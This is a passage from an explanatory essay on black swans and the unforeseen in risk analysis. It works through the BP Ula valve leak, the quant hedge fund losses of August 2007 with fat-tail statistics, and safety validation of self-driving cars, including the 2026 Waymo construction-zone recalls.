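Most of what the team missed was an unknown known. Other people at BP knew about this type of corrosion, and the company's risk assessment for Ula described it. In 2008 it had broken two of four bolts elsewhere on the installation. But nobody consulted the company's materials specialist about the valve. The association's report ends with a checklist of 13 questions for risk analysts, including whether they have taken special measures to find knowledge that others have and they lack, and whether they have brought in people from outside the team. Either question could have led BP's team to the specialist.

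Another item on the checklist is whether analysts have listed their assumptions and assessed what would happen if these were wrong. Analysts could have caught the problem this way even without the specialist, because the seepage was a sign that the bolts might no longer be dry.

The team believed that a leak of this water could not cause a major accident. If they had considered a sudden break and dismissed it as too unlikely, their mistake was of Aven's third type. The relevant checklist question is whether anyone has tested the reasons for ignoring events of negligible probability. If they never thought of a sudden break, that possibility was another part of the unknown known.

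Nothing in the accident was an unknown unknown in Aven's sense. The investigators never found out why the valve began to seep, because only parts of its gaskets were left. But the possible causes they listed, such as faulty installation and ageing, were all familiar, so the cause is a known unknown.

One failure had little to do with surprise. A switch should have stopped production when the liquid in the separator fell too low, but it reacted about two minutes late. BP's maintenance programme required a test every year. The switch failed a test in 2009, and BP did not test it in 2010, 2011 or 2012. A classification of black swans would not have helped BP follow its own programme.

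The right question is easy to pick out once we know which bolts broke, and an engineer with a long list of small leaks cannot consult every expert about each one. But at Ula, asking a materials specialist about salty water leaking from a hot valve would have taken little effort and been a fairly obvious step.

### Should one term cover all three types?

Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, argue that "black swan" should mean only an unknown unknown. They use several cases to argue that the wider definition is misleading and counterproductive for managing risk. The Ula leak shows how the wider definition could mislead. The association calls a surprise that narrowly avoids disaster a "near-miss black swan". A manager could use this label to make the leak sound like bad luck, although the company already had the information it needed to prevent it.

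*Dragons, black swans and decisions* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2020) develops this complaint. It uses the mocking term "cygnology", from the Latin for swan, for a literature that keeps adding new types of event. The label "black swan" now covers events that surprise only some people and events that people thought too improbable to worry about. The physicist Didier Sornette has added "dragon kings", extreme outliers with a mechanism of their own that may make them predictable. Ale and colleagues add the "dragon", an event that people have imagined but dismissed as impossible and that has not happened yet. This is nearly the same as Aven's third type of black swan before such an event happens.

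Ale and colleagues are mainly concerned that managers of large companies increasingly call accidents black swans to avoid blame. A manager who can say that the organisation is too big for anyone to know what every operator is doing can use ignorance as a "get out of jail free" card. They also object when people skip a prescribed safety precaution and then claim to be surprised by an accident. The untested switch on Ula would be an example if anyone had called its failure a surprise.

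Aven argues for the wide definition on the grounds that each type needs a different response. The association's report keeps all three types and says that calling an event unthinkable does not justify doing nothing, because people can look for knowledge that others have and build systems that cope with surprises. In a presentation to the industry, Aven also asked whether managers had reviewed the results of an analysis in light of its limitations, a question that makes it harder for them to blame the analysts.

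Under the narrow definition, a black swan is something nobody knows about, so the sensible response is to protect the platform against fires and explosions whatever their cause. That would have been useful advice for an engineer on Ula, because the module where the valve broke had no fire protection on its load-bearing structure, and one of its walls was too weak for the explosion that engineers were supposed to plan for. But it would not have prompted anyone to call the materials specialist.

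The wide definition would not have done so either unless the engineer had considered the three types separately. Unknown knowns are a reason to ask other people, events dismissed as improbable are a reason to check the dismissal, and unknown unknowns are a reason for general protection. The types are useful, but the shared name adds little and makes the excuse easier. Haugen and Vinnem have the better argument about the word, but Aven's is better on what engineers should look for.

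Even so, the narrow definition excludes the original black swan, which was an unknown known because Australians knew about black swans long before de Vlamingh arrived. A danger can also change from an unknown unknown to an unknown known. According to Ale and colleagues, engineers had not realised that wind could make a bridge flutter and collapse until it happened to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. When the same effect forced the Erasmus Bridge in Rotterdam to close for repairs in 1996, the danger was an unknown known to its architects. Engineers can seldom be sure that nobody anywhere knows about a danger, so they would often be unable to tell whether an event met the narrow definition.

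Ale and colleagues go too far when they say that nothing can be done about unknown unknowns, since general protection such as a reactor's containment building works whatever causes the accident. The association makes a similar case for resilience, which it defines as the ability to absorb surprises as well as known stresses. Yet none of the 13 questions on its checklist is about resilience. The checklist mainly helps users find unknown knowns and bad assumptions, which Haugen and Vinnem would not call black swans.

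### Has the approach made a difference?

The new definition of risk seems to have changed how analysts talk more than how they work. Standal, Holen and colleagues (2023), in *An uncertain risk concept?*, interviewed 12 risk professionals at four Norwegian oil and gas companies. Most saw uncertainty as an important part of risk that probabilities do not fully capture, but they described little change in their methods. One called it an "academic issue that doesn't concern me". The new definition mainly helped them tell decision-makers about doubtful assumptions without seeming vague or indecisive. A risk manager with more than 30 years' experience said that analysts had become more open about their assumptions over the past decade, but was not sure that the new definition was the reason. The sample is small, and the researchers found participants through contacts at the companies, so the results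 may not be typical.

The industry's main standard for risk analysis has changed more clearly. *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap* (Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund, 2025) compares the standard's 2010 and 2024 editions. The new edition adopts the regulator's definition and adds ratings for the strength of knowledge. It also proposes that analysts judge each assumption by how much the results depend on it, how likely it is to be wrong and how strong the knowledge behind it is. An analyst who did this for the valve on Ula would have had to consider whether the bolts were still dry. However, the standard does not refer to resilience, and Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues note that its effect on practice still needs study.

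There is no good evidence that the approach has reduced accidents. According to the Norwegian Government, the number of incidents that could have become major accidents peaked in 2002, well before the new definition, and then gradually declined. An indicator that weights these incidents by their potential to kill was low in 2013 and 2014, higher in 2015 and 2016, and low again in 2017. Havtil counted 34 near-misses with major accident potential in 2025 and describes the level as stable since 2013, although the weighted indicator has improved over the long term. The industry also began separate projects to reduce oil and gas leaks in 2003, 2011 and 2017, so any improvement would be hard to attribute to Aven's ideas.

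Major accidents are too rare to show whether the new approach works. If one happened every 20 years on average, there would be a 61% chance of none in a given decade. If the new approach halved the rate, that chance would rise only to 78%, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the approach worked.

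## Bank risk models in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer model lost far more than their risk models had allowed for. Risk managers at banks should be better placed than offshore engineers to judge how bad a day can be, because they get new prices every trading day, whereas the engineers have few major accidents to learn from. David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, which ran some of the funds, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". On 13 August Goldman announced that outside investors were joining it, and Viniar told reporters that this was not a rescue, according to Euromoney's *Monday August 13*.

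### Three days of losses

Hedge funds seldom disclose their trades, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) reconstructed the week by simulating a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day the strategy bought American shares that had done worse than average the day before. It also sold short an equal value of shares that had done better, which means it borrowed and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less. Because the two halves were equal, the gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market should have largely cancelled out.

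Funds of this kind borrowed to magnify small profits. The last column of the table is based on positions worth eight times the fund's own money, a ratio Khandani and Lo consider realistic for the time.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 share index | Strategy without borrowing | Strategy with 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
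| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Sum for the week | +1.57% | −0.43% | −1.72% |

The strategy lost money on two days when the market rose. With borrowing, it lost more than a quarter of the fund's capital in three days, then regained most of it on Friday. Measured in standard deviations of the strategy's daily returns in 2006, the three-day loss was 7.6 and Friday's gain was 11.4. The simulation does not reproduce the 25-standard-deviation moves Viniar described, and he did not say exactly what had moved by that much.

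### Bad luck or a bad model?

Banks often summarise their risk as "value-at-risk", the most a portfolio should lose over a set period at a given probability. *To VaR, or Not to VaR, That is the Question* (2021) traces the standard treatment to the RiskMetrics Group, which in 1996 assumed as a first approximation that prices follow a bell curve. On that assumption, a portfolio loses at least 1.65 standard deviations on 5% of days, so one with a daily standard deviation of $10 million has a value-at-risk of $16.5 million at the 5% level. A bank can check this figure against ordinary trading within a year or two. But it doesn't show how much the portfolio will lose on the worst days, which depends on the shape of the distribution's tail.

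The table compares a bell curve with a power law. The bell-curve figures come from *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) and are based on 250 trading days a year. (Sigma means standard deviation.) The power-law figures use an exponent of 3, so doubling the size of a loss divides its probability by 2³, or 8. They start from an illustrative rate of one 5-sigma loss every 10 years.

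| Loss in one day | Bell curve | Power law with exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sigma | once in 13,900 years | once in 10 years |
| 10 sigma | once in 5 × 10²⁰ years | once in 80 years |
| 25 sigma | once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | once in 1,250 years |

(With 252 trading days in a year, the first figure is about 13,800.) A 10-sigma loss is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times rarer than a 5-sigma loss under the bell curve, but only 8 times rarer under the power law. In 2007, commentators described a 25-sigma day as a once-in-100,000-years event. Dowd and colleagues calculate that such a day is about as likely as winning Britain's National Lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

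A 25-sigma day is therefore overwhelming evidence against the bell curve. Suppose a risk manager had been almost certain of the bell curve and had given the power law in the table a one-in-a-million chance. After a single such day, by Bayes' rule, the power law would be about 10¹²⁶ times as likely as the bell curve. Only someone who had given every alternative zero probability could still blame bad luck. Taleb makes the same point about 10-sigma events, arguing that someone who reports one is much more likely to have chosen the wrong distribution than to have seen a real one.

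The defence that real losses have fat tails is stronger than Dowd and colleagues allow. They call it "true but irrelevant", since moving the decimal point a hundred places would still leave a 25-sigma day practically impossible. But a power law moves it more than 130 places, so that such a day comes once in 1,250 years, and a bank with many funds and markets should expect one somewhere.

Share prices show the same mismatch. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a bell curve to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index and gets a probability of 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁷ for a fall of more than 10% in a day, yet the largest fall in the same data was nearly 14%. Without assuming any particular curve, the paper also calculates that a fall of more than 15% could happen at most about once every nine years. This upper limit is too loose to serve as a forecast, but it shows how little the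 data alone can rule out.

Viniar seems to have drawn the right conclusion, since he also said the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be". But the lesson had been lost by January 2015, when, according to Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements*, his successor, Harvey Schwartz, described a jump in the Swiss franc as "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move".

### The turkey and the two domains

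Taleb's best-known example of this kind of error is a turkey, adapted from a chicken used by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A farmer feeds the turkey every day for 1,000 days and then kills it. Each meal strengthens the turkey's belief that people are kind to turkeys, so its confidence is highest just before it dies. If it started with no opinion and used the same formula as the gambler with the unfamiliar coin, after 1,000 meals it would put the chance of another at 1,001 in 1,002.

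The hedge funds were in a similar position. Strategies that buy falling shares and sell rising ones tend to smooth out price movements. Khandani and Lo argue that as more money followed these strategies, measured volatility fell, and managers used the low figures to justify more borrowing. Unlike the turkey, the managers had a warning, because returns were shrinking. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. A fund with positions worth twice its capital in 1998 would have needed positions worth almost nine times its capital in 2007 to earn the same return.

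Whether a long record is reassuring depends on what it measures. Taleb divides random quantities between two imaginary countries. In Mediocristan, no single observation can change the total much. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. In Extremistan, one observation can make up most of the total. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

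Under a bell curve, two 3-sigma losses in a row (about 2 in a million) are far more likely than one 6-sigma loss (about 1 in a billion), so ruin tends to come from a run of bad days, and a bank has time to react. In Extremistan, ruin is more likely to come from one very bad day. Large losses there also have no typical size. Losses beyond 4 sigma average about 4.2 sigma under a bell curve but 6 sigma under a power law with exponent 3.

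A market with fat tails has more quiet days than one that follows a bell curve. In a bell curve, 68% of observations fall within one standard deviation of the average. Taleb puts the figure at between 75% and 95% for fat-tailed quantities such as market prices.

Samples from fat-tailed distributions are misleading because they usually miss the rare values that matter most. When wealth is distributed so that 20% of people own 80% of it, about 92% of observations lie below the true average. Taleb calculates that it takes about 10¹¹ observations to estimate this average as reliably as 30 observations would under a bell curve. A standard measure of tail fatness uses the sum of price changes raised to the fourth power. Taleb found that a single observation accounted for 94% of this sum for silver over 46 years and about 80% for the S&P 500, compared with less than 1% under a bell curve. A risk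 manager whose data left out that one day would have reached a very different conclusion about the tails.

Also, a single huge movement can show that a distribution has fat tails, but a record without one cannot show that the tails are thin. Trading on 12 August 2019 made Argentina's stock market look much riskier than it had before. Taleb concludes that people should assume fat tails unless they understand the process well. This seems sensible for share prices. For human height, we have biology as well as data, so we can assume that nobody will be 10 metres tall.

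### The fourth quadrant

Fat tails do the most harm when a great deal depends on the size of an event. With a simple payoff, only whether the event happens matters, as in a fixed bet. With a complex payoff, the gain or loss also depends on how large the event is. Taleb combines this distinction with his two countries to make four quadrants:

| | Simple payoff | Complex payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediocristan** | First: a $10 bet that the next passenger is over 2 metres tall | Second: the total weight of the passengers in a lift |
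| **Extremistan** | Third: a $10 bet that shares will fall by more than 10% tomorrow | Fourth: the loss on borrowed money if they do |

Taleb regards statistical methods as fairly safe in the first three quadrants. Misjudging the tail loses someone $10 in the third quadrant but can bankrupt a fund in the fourth, so he advises people to stay out of the fourth or limit what they can lose there.

A small error in estimating the chance of a loss can turn an average gain into an average loss. Khandani and Lo describe a gamble that pays $100,000 with a probability of 98% and loses $1 million with a probability of 2%, for an average gain of $78,000. They argue that such a gamble can suit investors who understand it and can survive the loss. But if the chance of loss is really 10%, the gamble loses an average of $10,000. A run of 20 wins would hardly distinguish the two cases, since its probability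 is 67% if the chance of loss is 2% and 12% if it is 10%.

Many of the hardest-hit funds would have ranked near the top if investors had judged them only by how often they made money. This is partly why Taleb distrusts contests that score forecasters on how often they are right.

### Two separate failures

Every risk manager had listed the fund's daily loss as a quantity, but the bell curve was the wrong shape for it. A model with fat tails would have allowed for the losses, which made them a grey swan. But the models also had no mechanism for many funds selling the same holdings at once.

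Khandani and Lo's explanation is that one or more large funds or trading desks had to sell in a hurry. These sellers may have lost money on mortgages and needed cash, and shares were among the easiest things to sell. Closing their positions meant selling the shares they owned, which pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares they had sold short, which pushed their prices up. Every fund with the same positions lost money on both halves of its portfolio. Some of these funds then cut their positions to satisfy lenders or internal limits, which moved prices further.

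Borrowing made this worse. With 8:1 leverage, a fund with $100 million of its own money holds positions worth $800 million. If it loses 11.33% of its own money, as the simulated fund did on the Wednesday, it has about $89 million left. To return to 8:1, it must cut its positions to about $709 million. An $11 million loss therefore leads to about $91 million of trades, in shares that other funds are trying to trade in the same direction.

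Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' accounts and call their explanation tentative. The Friday rebound is good evidence for it, because prices would not have recovered so quickly if the companies' prospects had changed. Goldman reached a similar conclusion in a report quoted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007). The bank blamed a rush to reduce borrowing and a shortage of buyers and sellers, and found no news about the companies that would explain the price changes.

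A model with fatter tails would have implied that managers should hold more capital, but it would not have shown that the danger grew as more funds bought the same shares. The strategy's own history could not have shown this either. In August 1998, Russia's default caused huge losses at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that traded mainly in bonds. The turmoil had little or no effect on the simulated share strategy, so a manager who estimated the tail from that episode would have been reassured.

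The profession already knew about forced selling, which had done much of the damage in 1998, so the mechanism was not an unknown unknown. Khandani and Lo compare August 2007 with the crash of 1987 and the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s. They think people had failed to appreciate how crowded this particular strategy had become. Each manager knew their own fund's positions, but nobody could add up all the funds' positions because funds keep their trades secret. The number of other funds with the same holdings was a known unknown for a manager who had asked about it and an unknown unknown for one who hadn't.

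Asking would have been worthwhile, because there were indirect signs. For example, the correlation between an index of multi-strategy hedge funds and an index of emerging-market hedge funds rose from 7% before 2001 to 52% afterwards, which suggests that trouble could spread more easily between different kinds of fund. However, Khandani and Lo assembled this evidence after the losses, when they knew what to look for.

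### Lo and Mueller's levels of uncertainty

In *WARNING*, Lo and Mueller (2010) divide uncertainty into five levels according to how far evidence can reduce it, and compare three of the levels to casinos. This classification helps explain why more data would have fixed one failure but not the other.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete certainty | Nothing is left to chance | Newton's laws of motion |
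| 2. Risk | The outcomes and their odds are known | An honest casino with published odds |
| 3. Fully reducible uncertainty | The outcomes are known, and enough data will reveal the odds | An honest casino that doesn't publish its odds |
| 4. Partially reducible uncertainty | Data help only up to a point | A casino that may be dishonest and changes its rules without notice |
| 5. Irreducible uncertainty | Neither data nor thought can supply odds | The deepest questions of religion |

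Assuming the wrong tail is in principle a Level 3 problem, because a long enough record would show the right shape. Judging by Taleb's figures, that record might have to be longer than any market has existed. Lo and Mueller put August 2007 at Level 4, because the effect of a fund's trades depends on what its competitors hold and how they react, and both keep changing. Even an infinite record of past prices would not show how competitors will react next time.

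Lo and Mueller's example of Level 5 is from 2008, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission temporarily banned short selling in the shares of certain financial companies. The ban eventually covered 799 securities, and funds could not use strategies like the simulated one on those securities. Lo and Mueller say nobody could have modelled this. But their checklist for fund managers lists restrictions on short selling under Level 5, along with terrorism, fraud and a flu pandemic. A manager who uses the checklist is aware of these dangers, so they are known unknowns. The levels describe how far evidence can help, not whether a manager is aware of a danger.

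Lo and Mueller dislike the black swan metaphor because they think it encourages helplessness. They point out that rare events can be predictable. Only 49 total solar eclipses of a certain type will occur in 10,000 years, and astronomers can predict each of them. A statistician who knew only how often such events occur would predict them badly. With 100 years of data on an event that has a 2% chance each year, the estimate of that chance has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Understanding the cause can therefore help far more than a longer record. The comparison with finance is optimistic, though, because traders, unlike planets, react to forecasts and to each other.

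For the uncertainty that remains, Lo and Mueller recommend position limits and "stop-loss" rules, under which a manager cuts a bet after losing a certain amount. Critics call such rules arbitrary because they come from outside the model. Lo and Mueller reply that this is a reason to have them, since the model may be missing something. In August 2007, however, managers who cut their positions between Tuesday and Thursday locked in their losses, missed Friday's rebound and added to the selling. A stop-loss rule that protects one fund can therefore become dangerous when many funds follow it at once. Limits on borrowing and position size avoid this problem if managers set them before trouble starts.

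### Measuring exposure instead of predicting events

Taleb recommends studying what an event would do to a portfolio instead of predicting the event. He illustrates the difference with a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall. If there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, the average change is a fall of 2.3%, so the bet is consistent with the trader's view.

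The practical test is whether losses accelerate as a shock grows. Suppose two funds estimate their losses for market falls of different sizes. Fund A owns $200 million of shares. Fund B has sold other investors insurance against a crash, so it loses little if the market falls slightly but a lot if it falls sharply.

| Fall in the market | Fund A loses | Fund B loses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 million | $6 million |
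| 10% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 15% | $30 million | $50 million |

A manager who expects a 10% fall will consider the funds equally risky, and one who looks only at small falls will prefer Fund B. But suppose the fall is as likely to be 5% as 15%. Fund A still loses $20 million on average, while Fund B loses

(6 + 50) ÷ 2 = $28 million.

The extra $8 million is Fund B's cost of misjudging the size of the shock. Taleb calls this pattern fragility. The test doesn't require the probability of a crash, which is the hardest number to estimate. It also still works if both funds have misjudged their losses by the same amount at every level.

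Testing for an accelerating loss requires a variable to shock, which is a serious objection. A fund like the simulated one would have tested for a fall in the market and found almost no effect, because its long and short positions were meant to cancel out. It could have passed the test on Monday and lost more than a quarter of its capital by Thursday. The test therefore seems to depend on the same incomplete list of dangers.

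A defender of the test can reply that the manager should shock the fund's own holdings, whatever might cause them to move. Many different events could hurt a fund, but most do so by moving the prices of what it holds or by making its lenders nervous. If every position moves against the fund with $800 million of positions and $100 million of its own money, a 1% move costs $8 million and a 2% move costs $16 million. A 3% move costs $24 million, plus, say, another $10 million from selling in a hurry if lenders demand their money back once the fund has lost a fifth of its capital. The average loss from moves of 1% and 3% is then $21 million, compared with $16 million from a 2% move. The manager can tell from this difference that the fund is fragile without having thought of crowded trades.

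This reply is good but incomplete. The $10 million is a guess, because the true figure depends on how many other funds are selling, which nobody knew. The test could also miss a ban on short selling, which doesn't move prices in the way the test assumes. Still, the test suggests that borrowing less would help. Without borrowing, the simulated strategy lost 6.85% in the three days instead of 27.4%.

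Khandani and Lo point out that if all managers agreed to cut their borrowing, each would have a reason to break the agreement, because the higher returns from borrowing more attract investors. A manager who had run the test in 2006 and acted on it might have lost clients long before the decision proved right in August 2007.

### The statisticians' objections

*The American Statistician* published several reviews of *The Black Swan* in August 2007, the month of the losses. Aaron Brown recommended the book but complained that Taleb wrote as if he had never heard of robust methods, which prevent a few extreme values from dominating a result, or nonparametric methods, which do not assume a particular curve. Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe thought many of Taleb's criticisms of statistics were unfounded. Taleb replied in the same issue, in *Black Swans and the Domains of Statistics*, that the problem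 lies in where people apply statistical methods.

In his 2020 book, Taleb answers Brown's complaint more technically. He argues that in Extremistan a robust measure may ignore the observations that carry the information. Nonparametric methods that rely only on past frequencies have a different problem. An engineer who uses them to design a levee will assign zero probability to a flood higher than the worst on record. But the worst flood on record was itself higher than any before it, so the same method would have missed it.

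Taleb is right about methods that stop at the worst past observation, but not all nonparametric methods do. The upper limit for the Dow Jones index assumes no particular curve and still covers falls larger than any in the data. Taleb himself recommends a statistical method, in which the exponent of a power law is estimated and used to calculate the average. The two sides disagree less about whether statistics can deal with fat tails than about how often its users choose suitable methods. The use of bell curves in August 2007 supports Taleb on the second question.

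Statistics Views' *Uncertainty, Statistical Science, and Black Swans*, a later reply, argues that European naturalists were too certain that all swans were white, and that scientists can avoid this mistake by attaching probabilities to everything they are unsure of. It recommends hierarchical models, which also treat a model's own parameters as uncertain. These would help when a model gives extreme losses too low a probability, since a risk manager who is unsure of the standard deviation will consider such losses more likely. The article concedes that they would not help with a mechanism that nobody has listed.

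### Scoring how black a swan was

Some physicists have tried to settle by calculation which events deserve the name. De Marzo, Gabrielli and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Unexpected*, start with a list of past events of one kind, such as air crashes ranked by the number of deaths. If the sizes follow a power law with no visible limit, the ranking has a characteristic pattern. If the largest events are smaller than this pattern implies, the distribution probably has a ceiling, and the size of the shortfall gives an estimate of where it is. The "blackness" of a new event is then

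β = (new event − previous record) ÷ (estimated ceiling − previous record).

An event below the previous record has a negative score and is a white swan. An event that breaks the record but stays below the estimated ceiling scores between 0 and 1 and is a grey swan. An event above the ceiling scores more than 1 and is a black swan. Suppose the record is 100 and the next event measures 150. If the estimated ceiling is 125, the score is 2 and the event is a black swan. If the data are so sparse that the ceiling could be as high as 1,100, the score is only 0.05 and the event is a grey swan. A large event is therefore surprising only if past data seemed to show how large such events could get.

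Before March 1974, air crashes seemed to have a ceiling of about 200 deaths. That month, the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 981 killed 346 people. The ceiling had risen because airlines had begun to fly wide-body aircraft, which carried about twice as many passengers. De Marzo and colleagues argue that black swans come from such jumps in the ceiling, since a power law with fixed limits produces only grey swans.

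They scored ten events. Flight 981 was the blackest, and the First World War, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the footballer Lionel Messi's 455 league goals in Spain were also black swans. The Second World War was grey, because people already knew from the First how deadly a war could be. The stock market crash of October 1987 was also grey, which agrees with Taleb's classification. Messi's goals fit Taleb's definition less well, because it requires an extreme impact.

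De Marzo and colleagues call the score an "objective" measure of surprise, although for Taleb, whether an event is a black swan always depends on the observer. The score is objective in that anyone who uses the same list and method will get the same answer. But it measures the surprise of an imaginary observer who knows only the list. The engineers who designed wide-body aircraft knew how many seats the planes had, so they could have foreseen a crash with 346 deaths. De Marzo and colleagues partly accept this, saying that studying a system's surroundings can sometimes reveal that a ceiling has risen.

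The imaginary observer also rules out unusually little. Because few pandemics are on record, the estimated ceiling for them is very high, and one would have to kill more than 5 billion people to count as a black swan. The score therefore measures what people had grounds to rule out from the record, which may be very different from what they expected. It also assumes a power law, so it doesn't measure how surprised a risk manager who had trusted the bell curve would have been.

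## Automated driving: testing for situations nobody has listed

Like risk managers at banks, developers of self-driving cars have a lot of data but still have to prepare for situations it doesn't contain. Their main guide is the standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, for example when the software misjudges what the sensors detect. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

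### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, by whether the developers know about a scenario and whether the car behaves hazardously in it. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car stops at an ordinary red light | Area 2: low sun blinds a camera, and the developers have found this out |
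| **Unknown** | Area 4: the car copes with a strange vehicle that nobody has tested it on | Area 3: the software misses a certain kind of closure sign, and nobody has noticed |

The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 as small as possible. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Developers identify hazards and decide how much risk may remain. They then look for weaknesses in the system and the conditions that would expose them, and change the system or restrict its use where necessary. They can test known scenarios one at a time. For unknown ones, they explore real roads and run long fleet tests to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep monitoring the cars after release.

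"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, so Area 3 includes what Aven calls unknown knowns. These may well make up most of it, since a road worker or school bus driver will have seen many things that a software engineer has not.

### Closed freeways in Phoenix and San Francisco

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo driverless taxi drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The company stopped its freeway rides that month and decided on a recall in June. It told the regulator that the software failed to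 recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and gives 16 June as the start date of the software update.

The scenario moved from area 3 to area 2 of ISO 21448 in April, when people at Waymo learned that their cars could miss a closure. The update was supposed to move it to area 1, and freeway rides resumed later in the year. But on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting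 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once over closed freeway lanes and once over police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

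Either the update had not fixed the problem, or the November closure differed from the earlier ones in a way that affected the software and was still in area 3. Either way, it was too early to treat freeway closures as safe. Construction zones are on any driver's list of hazards, so they were never an unknown unknown, but people at Waymo presumably did not know before April that their software would fail in them.

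### What a record without failures shows

A developer who has tested a car for a long time without a fatal crash would like to know how safe it is. Suppose that each of *n* miles carries the same independent chance *p* of a fatal crash. The chance of no fatal crash in *n* miles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

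Statisticians call this the rule of three. The point behind it is that seeing no events does not make the risk zero, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with a classic statement of it.

American drivers have had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better, a developer needs about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person dies, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The best-known version of this argument is *Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, cites it as a reason to look for other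 measures of safety.

Measuring a rate is also harder than showing that it is below a limit. To measure a death rate as low as human drivers' to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

The same method is practical for more frequent events. In one ISO 21448 example, an automatic emergency braking system must not brake by mistake more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 500 billion miles a year and have 250,000 such collisions, they have one every 2 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 6 million miles without a mistaken braking. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing the mileage that such tests require. All had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

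The assumption that every mile carries the same independent risk is doubtful. Philip Koopman has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, he points out that every software update, which may come weekly, and every change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier miles. He adds that the human rate used for comparison varies a good deal with circumstances. The 13 Waymo entries from the spring described above also cast doubt on independence. They happened on only three days, probably because cars with the same software kept meeting the same closures. If failures come in clusters, a million miles without one is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

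The rule of three also applies to only one kind of event, chosen in advance. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) corrects it for bounding *k* unseen kinds at once by replacing the 3 with −ln(0.05/*k*). For 1,000 kinds, the bound on each becomes about 9.9/*n*. But a tester has to supply *k*, and nobody knows how many kinds of event are missing from a list.

### Taleb's maximum ignorance estimate

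An upper bound is deliberately pessimistic. *Maximum Ignorance Probability and Rare Events* (Taleb, 2026) instead proposes a central estimate for events rarely or never observed. Taleb derived it earlier in a blog post, *Maximum Ignorance Probability, with application to surgery's error rates* (2021).

Suppose that an event has occurred *m* times in *n* independent trials. For any value of *p*, one can calculate the probability *q* of seeing *m* events or fewer. Taleb chooses the *p* that makes *q* as uninformative as possible, which means maximising its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

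H = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of H is ln(1 − *q*) − ln *q*, which is zero when *q* = 1/2. The estimate is therefore the value of *p* at which a count as low as the observed one had an even chance of occurring. With no events, this means

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1/2, so *p* = 1 − (1/2)^(1/*n*) ≈ 0.69/*n*.

A surgeon who has lost none of 60 patients gets an estimated death rate of 1.15%, although the simple frequency is zero. A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death gets an estimate of about 0.25 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a quarter of the upper bound of 1.09. A company could quote the lower figure and a regulator the higher one, using the same data.

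Taleb shows that this is the smallest estimate of its type that never falls as the number of events rises and is too low at most half the time. That is reasonable for a best guess, but someone deciding whether to allow cars on the road will usually want an estimate that is too low less often.

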